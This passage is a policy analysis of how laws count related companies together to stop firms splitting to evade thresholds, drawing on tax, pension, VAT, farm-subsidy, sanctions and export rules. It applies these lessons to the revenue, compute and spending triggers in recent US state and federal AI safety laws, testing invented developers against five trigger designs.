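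Congress first relied on purpose tests, which denied the low bracket to companies that owners had set up to get it. Shop owners could often answer truthfully that separate companies protected each shop from the others' debts. In 1964 Congress let groups keep a low bracket for each company if they paid an additional 6 percent tax on each company's first $25,000 of income. The additional tax cost the twenty shops $30,000 and still left them $93,500 better off.

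The Tax Reform Act of 1969 stopped relying on motive. By 1975 it had phased in a limit of one low tax bracket for each controlled group, which the members could divide among themselves as they liked. A parent and its subsidiaries formed a group at 80 percent ownership. Companies with the same owners formed one if five or fewer people together held at least 80 percent of each company and their identical holdings added up to more than 50 percent. A person's identical holding is the smallest stake he or she has in any of the companies.

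The 80 percent test let some companies with the same majority owner avoid being counted together. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 percent of a fertilizer company and at least 87.5 percent of a popcorn company. An unrelated man owned the rest of the fertilizer company and none of the popcorn company. The Treasury counted both men towards the 80 percent, but in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982) the Supreme Court counted only people with shares in every company. Vogel's own stake in the fertilizer company was 2.51 points short, so each company kept its own tax bracket. Congress dropped the 80 percent requirement for tax brackets in 2004, and a flat corporate rate replaced the brackets in 2018.

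The same contest played out faster in pension law. A company that gives its owner a tax-favoured pension plan must also cover enough of its ordinary staff. Two doctors could each set up a one-person company, have the companies buy equal halves of a partnership, and have the partnership employ the nurses. Neither company held more than half, so neither controlled the partnership, and the doctors' plans covered only the doctors. The US Tax Court accepted such arrangements in *Kiddie* (1978) and *Garland* (1979).

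Congress responded in 1980 with rules on affiliated service groups, which apply even without common control. If a doctor's company owns any part of a practice and regularly works with it, the two count as one employer. A firm that mainly serves the practice, doing work that employees used to do, can also be included if the practice's highly paid people own at least 10 percent of it. Congress added rules for leased staff and management companies in 1982, and in 1984 it authorized the Treasury to write regulations against any new workarounds. Owners could avoid the earlier ownership test by stopping at exactly half, so the new rules relied on who did the work and for whom.

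### VAT lines in Japan and Britain

Japan introduced a value added tax in April 1989 at 3 percent. A company normally pays the tax on its sales minus the tax on its purchases. Companies with sales of up to ¥500 million could use a simplified method, which assumed that purchases made up 80 percent of sales, or 90 percent for wholesalers. Most of them therefore paid 0.6 percent of sales, whatever their actual value added, so the gain from splitting a larger company to get under the limit depended on its value added. A retailer with ¥900 million of sales and value added of 35 percent of sales would owe ¥9.45 million a year as one company, but ¥5.4 million in total as two companies with ¥450 million of sales each.

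In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009), the economist Kazuki Onji compared the size distribution of Japanese companies before and after the tax and found a new cluster just below ¥500 million. He interprets the cluster as large firms that disguised themselves as several small ones by incorporating parts of their business separately. The comparison over time is good evidence that the tax caused the cluster, but weaker evidence of splitting, because a company that held back its sales would appear in the same place.

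Japan mostly responded by reducing what firms could gain from staying under the threshold, which it lowered in steps to ¥50 million by 2004. A company's status also depended on its sales two years earlier, so a new company had no sales figure to test and could be exempt from the tax altogether for two years. Since 2014, a new company has lost that exemption if an owner holding more than half of it, or any one company related to that owner, has sales above ¥500 million.

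Britain relies on officials' judgement instead. A business must register for VAT once its sales pass £90,000 in twelve months. A couple might run a pub with £70,000 of drink sales in the husband's name and £60,000 of food sales in the wife's, and neither would have to register. Under the Value Added Tax Act 1994, the tax authority can direct that they be treated as one taxable person if the separation is artificial, taking into account their financial, economic and organisational links. A shared kitchen, bank account and licence would all be evidence of such links.

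When Parliament first gave officials this power in 1986, they could use it only if they found that avoiding registration was a main reason for the separation. Parliament removed that condition in 1997, and officials have since had to look at the links between the businesses instead of the owners' motives. But a direction applies only from the date officials make it, so a couple that is caught keeps the tax it has already saved and loses almost nothing by trying. The economists Li Liu, Ben Lockwood and colleagues found in tax records that British companies still bunch below the registration threshold, though some of them may have turned customers away instead of splitting.

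### Why farm payment limits keep failing

The US government has capped farm subsidies per person since 1970. Farmers can collect more by adding recipients, and they have done so through half a century of reforms.

By the mid-1980s the main limit on federal farm payments was $50,000, and one farmer could hold shares in many companies, each with its own limit. A 1987 law restricted each farmer to payments through three entities. A farmer could still receive double the limit by taking $50,000 directly and owning half of two companies that each took $50,000. In 2008 Congress ended this with an aggregation rule called direct attribution, which traces every payment through up to four layers of ownership to a living person and counts it against that person's limit.

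However, direct attribution did not stop partnerships from adding members to gain more limits. Each member of a general partnership has a separate limit if he or she is "actively engaged in farming", and active management is enough to qualify. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the definition of management was so broad that officials had trouble checking claims. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture limited many partnerships to one member who qualifies through management alone, with up to three for large or complex farms, but Congress had told it to exempt family farms. The 2018 farm law then widened the definition of "family" to include cousins, nieces and nephews.

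A 2025 law raised the limit to $155,000 and extended the partnership treatment to limited liability companies that don't pay corporate tax. Eight relatives who farm through such a company could previously receive $125,000 between them, and can now receive $1.24 million if all eight qualify. Congress has loosened the rule about as often as it has tightened it, so some of the weakness is a choice.

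### Half owned by a blacklisted company

Sanctions and export blacklists need aggregation rules for a different reason. They apply to companies named on a list, and a listed company can avoid the restrictions by acting through another company.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury bureau that runs US sanctions, treats any company as blocked if a blocked person owns at least half of it. Until August 2014, it advised that the stakes of several blocked owners were not added together if each held less than half, according to White & Case. Two sanctioned businessmen could therefore own 25 percent each without the company being blocked. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) changed the rule so that such stakes are added together.

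The ownership test applies separately at each level of a chain. Suppose a blocked person owns half of company A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C. Sanctions cover all three companies, although the person's economic share of C is only 12.5 percent. If the blocked person instead owns 49 percent of each of two companies, and each of those owns half of a third, the person's economic share of the third is 49 percent, but none of the companies is blocked. As Cleary Gottlieb explains, this is because the test ignores stakes held by a company that is itself less than half owned by blocked people. The method is crude, but an exporter can apply it without estimating anyone's influence.

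According to Baker McKenzie, a genuine sale outside US jurisdiction that takes blocked owners from 50 to 49 percent ends the automatic blocking. Many sales are not genuine. In *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), OFAC describes an oligarch who gave his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. OFAC blocked the foundations' funds from passing through American banks and later added the foundations to its sanctions list.

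The guidance lists signs of a sham, such as a price no stranger would accept, a transfer to a relative, or a sale just before the owner's designation, but no sign or combination of signs is decisive. This adds a test of substance to an ownership rule, much as the FTC's purpose test does for mergers. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the rule had been useful because it drew a bright line, which companies must now reconcile with a wider inquiry. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

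The export-control agency, BIS, had no such rule until 2025. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need licences for American goods, and a listed company's legally distinct subsidiaries were not restricted unless BIS listed them too. Listed firms could form new companies faster than officials could add names. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS copied OFAC's 50 percent standard, partly because exporters already had the software and habits to apply it. The rule covered companies that listed firms owned, but not the listed firms' parents or sister companies. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership data, explains that listed firms' stakes were added together, so if one owned 35 percent of a company and another owned 15 percent, the rule covered that company and any company of which it owned half.

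BIS also dealt with stakes below half, though less firmly. A significant minority stake or a shared director became a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to look further. An exporter that does not know how much of a customer a listed firm owns must find out, apply for a licence or use an exception, and it is liable even for an honest mistake. This shifts the tracing of ownership from a small agency to thousands of companies, some of which sell to places where share registers are secret.

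The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). It was in force for six weeks, with a temporary licence covering some transactions, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. BIS estimated that a year's suspension would save about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters. That is a small number for a rule with such reach, which suggests that the main burden was researching who owned each customer, or that exporters would have dropped the affected customers. BIS later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). During the suspension, exporters don't have to count shares, but a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed parent can still get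 them into trouble.

### One service or five

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states and meet the user numbers in three successive years. The financial test covers the whole corporate group, because the Act defines an undertaking to include every company linked by direct or indirect control.

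A group could still try to stay under the user threshold by splitting a service, for example by turning a video site with 60 million users into two sites with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get under the thresholds, and allows the Commission to designate a company that does so.

In the best-known dispute, Apple argued in 2023 that it had five app stores, one for each kind of device, and three Safari browsers, most of them too small to count. The Commission treated the App Store as a single service, and Safari likewise, because each served the same purpose on every device. It therefore did not need Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, or to show why Apple had organized its products that way. The iPad's operating system did fall below the user threshold, but the Commission designated it in April 2024 after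 a separate investigation. A purpose test like Article 13 is probably most useful as a deterrent, since a firm that reorganizes to escape the rules leaves emails that show its intent. So far, the Commission has relied more on how it defines a service.

### What the lasting rules share

The 1969 tax rule lasted because it removed the gain from splitting a business, whatever the motive. A chain could have any number of companies and still got only one low tax bracket. Britain moved in the same direction in 1997, when it stopped considering why a couple ran their pub as two businesses. Under rules that tested motive first, officials had to contend with honest business reasons, which nearly every owner of a split business can give.

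They also used facts that somebody had already recorded. Tax officials could get shareholdings from company records, and exporters had been checking OFAC's lists for years. The farm rules had good records for tracing payments through companies, but poor ones for deciding whether a nephew had really helped to manage a farm.

Fixed percentages needed a backup rule because owners can set their stakes precisely to avoid them, as Vogel's 77.49 percent and the doctors' exact halves show. The more durable systems let officials reach cases below the threshold through a Treasury regulation, a VAT direction or a new entry on the sanctions list. Such a power works best if it can apply retroactively, which the British one cannot.

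The evidence here is thin. Most of it comes from statutes, judgments and enforcement cases, which record the schemes that officials noticed but rarely record how many owners quietly stopped at 49 percent. The 1969 reform reached every controlled group on the same timetable, so there were no similar groups outside it for comparison. Onji's study has the clearest measurement, but the ¥500 million line had no aggregation rule, so his results show how much firms want to split, not how well such a rule stops them. An obvious study would compare new Japanese companies before and after the 2014 change.

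### "Affiliate" in the AI laws

California and New York both count affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, whether control runs "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This definition is wider than the suspended export rule's.

New York's statute does not define control. US securities regulations use nearly the same wording and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, by contract or otherwise. A court could borrow that definition, but the legislature did not adopt it, so a developer with a complicated set of investors has to guess what the term covers.

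In the text of 22 July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an affiliate as an entity linked to another by control "through an intermediary", omitting the words "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the definition excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly but includes the same parent if it owns the developer through a holding company.

The omission is almost certainly a drafting error. The bill's cross-references point to lettered subsections such as (l) and (o), but its definitions are numbered, so the drafters apparently changed the letters to numbers without updating the references. A court might well read the definition generously, but a group could exploit the error just by holding its subsidiaries directly, as many already do. LegiScan had recorded no amendment by early September, and Congress can still restore the three words.

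The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), has a definition of control that settles most of these questions. It defines control as holding 25 percent of the votes, having the right to appoint a majority of the board, "or otherwise exercising a controlling influence". The first two parts can be checked, and the third covers other forms of control. American bank law has long used a similar structure. The bill also adds up users "across substantially similar offerings", which treats a split service the way the Commission treated Apple's app stores.

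### Four companies around one developer

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI over three years. A second company sells access to the model for $600 million a year and pays the developer a fee of $10 million a year, which is the developer's only revenue. On its own, the developer is below California's $500 million revenue threshold. It is also below the federal bill's $50 million threshold, because it has earned only $30 million in 36 months. It therefore has the heavier duties only if the second company's sales are counted with its own.

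| The second company is | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text read literally | Ball's definition of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly owned subsidiary, held directly | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| A joint venture in which the developer has half the votes and half the board | Unclear | Does not count if held directly | Counts |
| An investor with 20 percent of the votes that supplies all the computing | Probably does not count | Does not count | Counts only if its influence is controlling |
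| An independent sales partner | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The subsidiary is the easy case except under the federal wording, which would let the developer keep its own revenue at $30 million by charging its subsidiary a low fee. That is simpler than any of the restructurings the older regimes faced.

In the joint venture, neither partner can decide alone, but each can block the other. The state laws do not specify whether that counts as control. The venture would count under the Small Business Administration's concept of negative control, and also under a fixed 25 percent threshold. Counting all of its sales may be harsh on a partner that gets half the profit. European merger law divides a joint venture's outside sales equally between its parents, which would give the developer $310 million and leave it under the state threshold. New York's law lists joint ventures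 among the "persons" that can be developers, along with any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that train one model together could count as one developer there. The federal bill uses only the word "entity", so each partner could more easily argue that it had not trained the model itself.

The investor is the hardest case, and probably the most common, since training a frontier model costs more than most start-ups can raise without a cloud company. An investor that could switch off the developer's chips has great influence even if it owns few shares. But if the law counted the investor as an affiliate, its entire revenue would be added to the developer's. A start-up with no sales would become a large developer as soon as it signed a computing contract with one of the big cloud companies, the result venture-backed firms complained of in 2020. A narrower rule could add only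 the investor's income from the developer's models, which here is $600 million.

The same rule would also cover an independent sales partner, which no definition of affiliate can reach. The revenue the developer reports from such a partner depends on their contract. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company that controls a service until the customer receives it records the full price, while one that only licenses the technology records its fee. By changing who deals with the customer, the developer can move hundreds of millions of dollars off its books with no change in who uses the model. Under a law that counted all sales of access to the model, whoever made them, the developer would have to obtain the partner's sales figures by contract.

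Even in the easy case, the state wording leaves open the smaller question of how to count payments inside the group. If the subsidiary sold only $495 million and paid its parent a $10 million fee, adding the two companies' gross revenues would give $505 million. Consolidated accounts would cancel the fee and show $495 million. New York's definition refers to the gross revenues the companies "collectively had", which fits either method.

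### New York's ownership filings

A rule that counts related firms together depends on the authority knowing which firms are related, and New York has gone furthest in collecting that information. From 1 January 2027, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or anything else material changes. The five-year look-back helps reveal transfers made just before the law took effect, the kind OFAC regards as a warning sign.

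If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners with 50 percent or more. An investor with 30 percent would therefore appear in a private developer's filing but not after the developer went public. Officials could still find the investor in federal securities filings, but only if they knew to look there.

The filings also name the developer's owners but not the companies it owns. Of the four companies above, an official would learn of the investor if the developer is private. The joint venture, the subsidiary that books the sales and the sales partner would appear only if they were listed among the developer's trade names.

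The larger limit, which California also faces, is that a developer files nothing if it thinks it has stayed under $500 million in revenue. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. Over a year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold. The law also allows other penalties, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines for violations at up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. The office must publish the list of developers that have filed, so competitors, employees and reporters can notice who is missing.

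New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The office that will check the filings made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). With so few staff, it can't investigate every developer's contracts. Filings that listed each developer's subsidiaries, joint ventures and resellers, with the revenue of each, would spare it much of that work.

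## Five trigger designs applied to the same AI developers

An aggregation rule determines which firms' figures the law adds together. Lawmakers must also choose what to measure, and specialists disagree about which metric to use. Some would measure a firm's spending on AI, others its sales or its training compute. Still others would set several tests and cover any developer that meets at least one.

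### What to measure

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover firms instead of models. Dean Ball also wrote the model bill with the 25 percent control test. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay of a test based on last year's revenue.

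Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument is that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which took much compute to train. Rules that apply to large models cover none of these risks. American law regulates banks largely as firms, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one by one, because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks.

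Measuring spending also avoids some awkward questions about compute. One is whether repeated work counts when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Another is whether the law covers a new model trained below the threshold if the developer used a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan say lawmakers could answer such questions, but different states might answer them differently.

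Bommasani and colleagues object that general firm-level measures can miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and can cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The sample text partly addresses the problem of huge companies because it counts only research aimed at models with broad, human-like abilities. As for small developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending test may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to firms behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those firms.

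They also expect some developers to divide their spending among several companies. They reply that courts already disregard such arrangements in bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. But an obvious split can still work. The Treasury knew who owned Arthur Vogel's fertilizer and popcorn companies, and it lost because the statute did not combine them.

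*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) favors a test based on sales. Both authors work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so their employer gains from a test that exempts young companies, but their argument still deserves attention. A start-up may consist of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, who have raised over $100 million and spent much of it on chips. A compute or cost test can put it in the same class as Google, though it has nobody to write an impact report. A revenue test would instead cover firms with large sales, which can afford lawyers.

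A revenue test also avoids having to divide a model's cost among the firms that contributed to it. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from its own larger model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run cost under $1,000, that the research behind the examples cost millions, and that all the research by both companies cost close to $1 billion. A cost test could use any of these figures.

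Revenue measures a firm's ability to pay for compliance, not its ability to cause harm. The right threshold is also disputed. Appenzeller and Perault think a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold would still separate small firms from large ones, but it would exempt a laboratory with $20 billion in sales. In a later conversation, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, they mention a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annual sales after about 15 months. They regret that California's law treats it like Google or Meta. A legislator worried about misuse might want the law to cover a product that spread so fast.

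In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because capability tests, risk estimates and user numbers all come too late. They argue that a developer that uses less compute to avoid the threshold generally ends up with a less risky model, and they regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than avoidance.

Some of their advice is now out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Reinforcement learning now takes much more. A training count also leaves out the compute used at run time. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

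Appenzeller objects that a compute number in a statute is "just a time bomb", since chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years. At his figure of four quadrillion operations a second, one Nvidia H100 would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a chip a thousand times as fast would need about ten months. Compute thresholds therefore drift towards small developers, but slowly enough for a legislature to act. The more urgent problem is that they may miss dangerous models. According to Anthropic's December article, as quoted by backslashN, many of the company's 2026 models took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. backslashN worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

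In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that this would miss a system trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest, so they suggest one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, with any one of them sufficient. This any-of trigger would cover the specialised system that a measure of size misses.

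Like most any-of triggers, this one produces too many false alarms. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. They concede that triggers based on compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Even honest tests can mislead, since a developer that ran the simulated attack with a small token allowance could truthfully report that its model had failed.

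### Five developers and five designs

These developers are invented. Compute means the total for each developer's largest model, revenue means all sales, and research means AI research. The figures stay the same for three years, and each developer is a single company.

| Developer | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion |
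| Efficient lab | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Lab with little revenue | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| Distiller | 5 × 10^24 | $800 million | $300 million |
| Software group | 3 × 10^24 | $50 billion | $2 billion |

Design A resembles the EU's presumption. B is the test for the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois, and C is the test for "large" developers in the FRONTIER Act. D follows Anthropic's framework, simplified to count all revenue. E applies when a developer meets any two of D's three criteria, as in the rules for European company accounts. *C*, *R* and *S* again stand for compute, revenue and spending.

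| Design | Condition | Established lab | Efficient lab | Lab with little revenue | Distiller | Software group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *C* > 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | *C* > 10^26 and *R* > $500 million | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| C | *C* > 10^26 and, over 36 months, *R* > $50 million and *S* ≥ $1 billion | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| D | *C* > 10^25 and (*R* > $500 million or *S* > $1 billion) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
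| E | Two of: *C* > 10^25, *R* > $500 million, *S* > $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

B and C do not cover the efficient lab because its largest model took 20 percent fewer operations than their compute threshold. The lab has the same sales and research budget as the established lab, and its model may be just as good.

The lab with little revenue would need 50 times its current sales to meet B's revenue test. It is much closer to meeting C's. Its revenue over 36 months is $30 million, so it would need about $17 million a year instead of $10 million. It still has the light duties of a frontier developer under both designs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict work on such a lab's model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not do this to the efficient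 lab, because the power applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold.

A and D give the same result for all five developers but differ on smaller ones. For example, A covers a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $5 million a year and spends $80 million on research, but D does not. This difference will matter more each year as more developers pass 10^25 operations. B and C also differ on developers that the table leaves out. A lab with the same compute and research budget as the lab with little revenue, but with $100 million in yearly sales, would be large under C but not under B.

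E always covers every developer that D covers. D requires a developer to meet the compute threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold. E accepts either of those pairs, and also revenue with spending. The software group meets only the revenue and spending pair, because its largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the compute threshold.

Whether covering the software group is a mistake depends on how it spends its $2 billion. If the money goes into adding AI features to accounting software, the group is the kind of company Bommasani and colleagues did not want a firm-level test to cover. If the money goes into general-purpose models, Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover the group for the same reasons as any other developer. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's framework does, would exclude the group as long as that revenue was no more than $500 million.

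The extra pair becomes more useful as compute becomes a weaker predictor of capability. Suppose the established and efficient labs learned to build their next models with fewer than 10^25 operations each. A new lab that copied them, with the same $20 billion of sales and $15 billion of research spending, would fall outside A, B, C and D, but E would still cover it. E would not cover a new lab that copied the one with little revenue if it also used fewer than 10^25 operations, because it would exceed only the spending threshold.

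A spending test of $1 billion a year, like the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, gives the same five answers as design E if all the research is of the kind their text describes. A revenue test at $500 million covers the distiller, which all five designs miss, but misses the lab with little revenue. Neither test can replace the other, because spending identifies firms trying to build advanced models, while revenue identifies firms whose models people already use.

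### Training less to get out

A developer near a compute threshold could stay below it by training a smaller model, but the lower the threshold, the more capability it would give up. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves about every five months. At that rate, the established lab would lose about five months by halving its compute from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations, which would take it below the threshold in B and C. Cutting to 10^25 to escape A or D would set it back about 20 months, and the efficient lab about 14 months. These delays would probably be shorter for a lab that cut pre-training and kept its reinforcement learning.

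Even five months matters a lot to a company with $20 billion of sales, whose customers can switch to a rival. Staying below the threshold would also come too late for the established lab, because the laws behind B and C cover any developer that *has trained* a model above it. Only a newcomer that has never crossed the threshold could avoid the rules this way. Under E, training less does not help either of the two rich labs.

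### The firm that all five miss

The distiller trained its model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the lowest compute threshold in the table. It exceeds the revenue threshold by $300 million, but E requires it to meet a second criterion, and its research spending is less than a third of that threshold. The large training run that produced its teacher model counts only for the company that trained the teacher.

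Suppose the firm had instead fine-tuned an open model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and had added 10^24 of its own. If the original run counts, as it does in California, the total is 5.1 × 10^25, so A, D and E would all cover the firm, even with the same staff, budget and sales. A counting rule that treats fine-tuning and distillation so differently gives firms a reason to prefer distillation, whatever the technical merits.

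The New York State Senate first wrote a distillation clause into the RAISE Act and later dropped it. Even if the teacher model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the clause would have covered the distiller only after it had trained about fifteen such models. Each run cost about $7 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, and the bill's spending threshold was $100 million.

Adding a capability test as an alternative, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, could cover the distiller immediately if its model were good enough. If the model is well behind the best and has no dangerous speciality, leaving it out may be right. The compute and money figures can't show which is the case. Lowering D's compute threshold to 10^24 would cover the distiller, but also the software group and any other firm with large sales and a modest model of its own.

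### Splitting the established lab

Now suppose the established lab splits into a training company and a sales company. The training company keeps the researchers, trains the models, and pays for everything by selling new shares, which does not count as revenue. The sales company takes over the customers and all $20 billion of sales. No person or company controls both, so they are not affiliates.

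B and C now cover neither company. The training company has the compute and spends $15 billion a year but earns nothing, and the sales company has never trained a model. A still covers the training company because of its compute alone, and D and E still cover it because it exceeds the thresholds for compute and research spending.

This version of the split is hard to finance. The training company's shareholders would be paying $15 billion a year for models that someone else sells. An independent board would have no reason to agree to that and would ask for a licence fee, which counts as revenue. B covers the training company again once the fee passes $500 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the sales. C covers it again at about $17 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the sales, so two independent companies would have almost no room to agree on a fee below C's threshold.

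The sales company could avoid paying a fee by buying $15 billion of new shares in the training company each year. If the shares carried votes, it would probably gain control soon. The two would then be affiliates, and the law would add the $20 billion of sales to the training company's figures. This is less certain with non-voting shares, because only a test of actual influence could link the two companies.

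If one parent owned both companies, the affiliate rules in B and C would undo the split, provided that Congress fixes the federal definition. If the law instead counted all revenue from selling access to a model, no matter which company sold it, the training company would be treated as having $20 billion in revenue, and B and C would cover it even if the two companies were independent.

Designs D and E still work when the lab splits into two companies, but not when it splits into three. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs only about $280 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in experiments, data and failed attempts. The lab could therefore keep the research in one company, give the final run to a second and move the customers to a third.

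| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research company | Below 10^25 | Little | About $14.7 billion |
| Company that does the final run | 2 × 10^26 | Below $500 million | About $0.3 billion |
| Sales company | None | $20 billion | Little |

Each company now exceeds only one threshold, so E covers none of them, and neither does D, which requires compute and money in the same company. Only A still covers the company that does the final run. The research company would have to keep its experiments small and hand its best methods to a separate business, which few labs would risk if that business were independent. Common ownership would remove that worry but would also make the companies affiliates under an aggregation rule.

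The wording of the compute criterion may block the three-way split even without common ownership. The definition in California's law, as CounselStack reproduces it, covers a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The quoted phrase probably refers to runs that have started but not finished, but it could also describe a research company that designs a model and orders the run from a contractor. If D and E used the phrase and courts read it that way, the research company would meet the compute criterion as well as the spending criterion, and both designs would cover it.

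A $20 billion company is unlikely to break itself up merely to avoid publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor. But companies separate research from sales for other reasons, and the effect on coverage is the same. Even where the trigger still covers the company that trains the model, none of the five designs gives any duties to the sales company, which sees customers trying to misuse the model. A law could require the developer to secure, by contract, information about such attempts before it lets anyone else sell its model.
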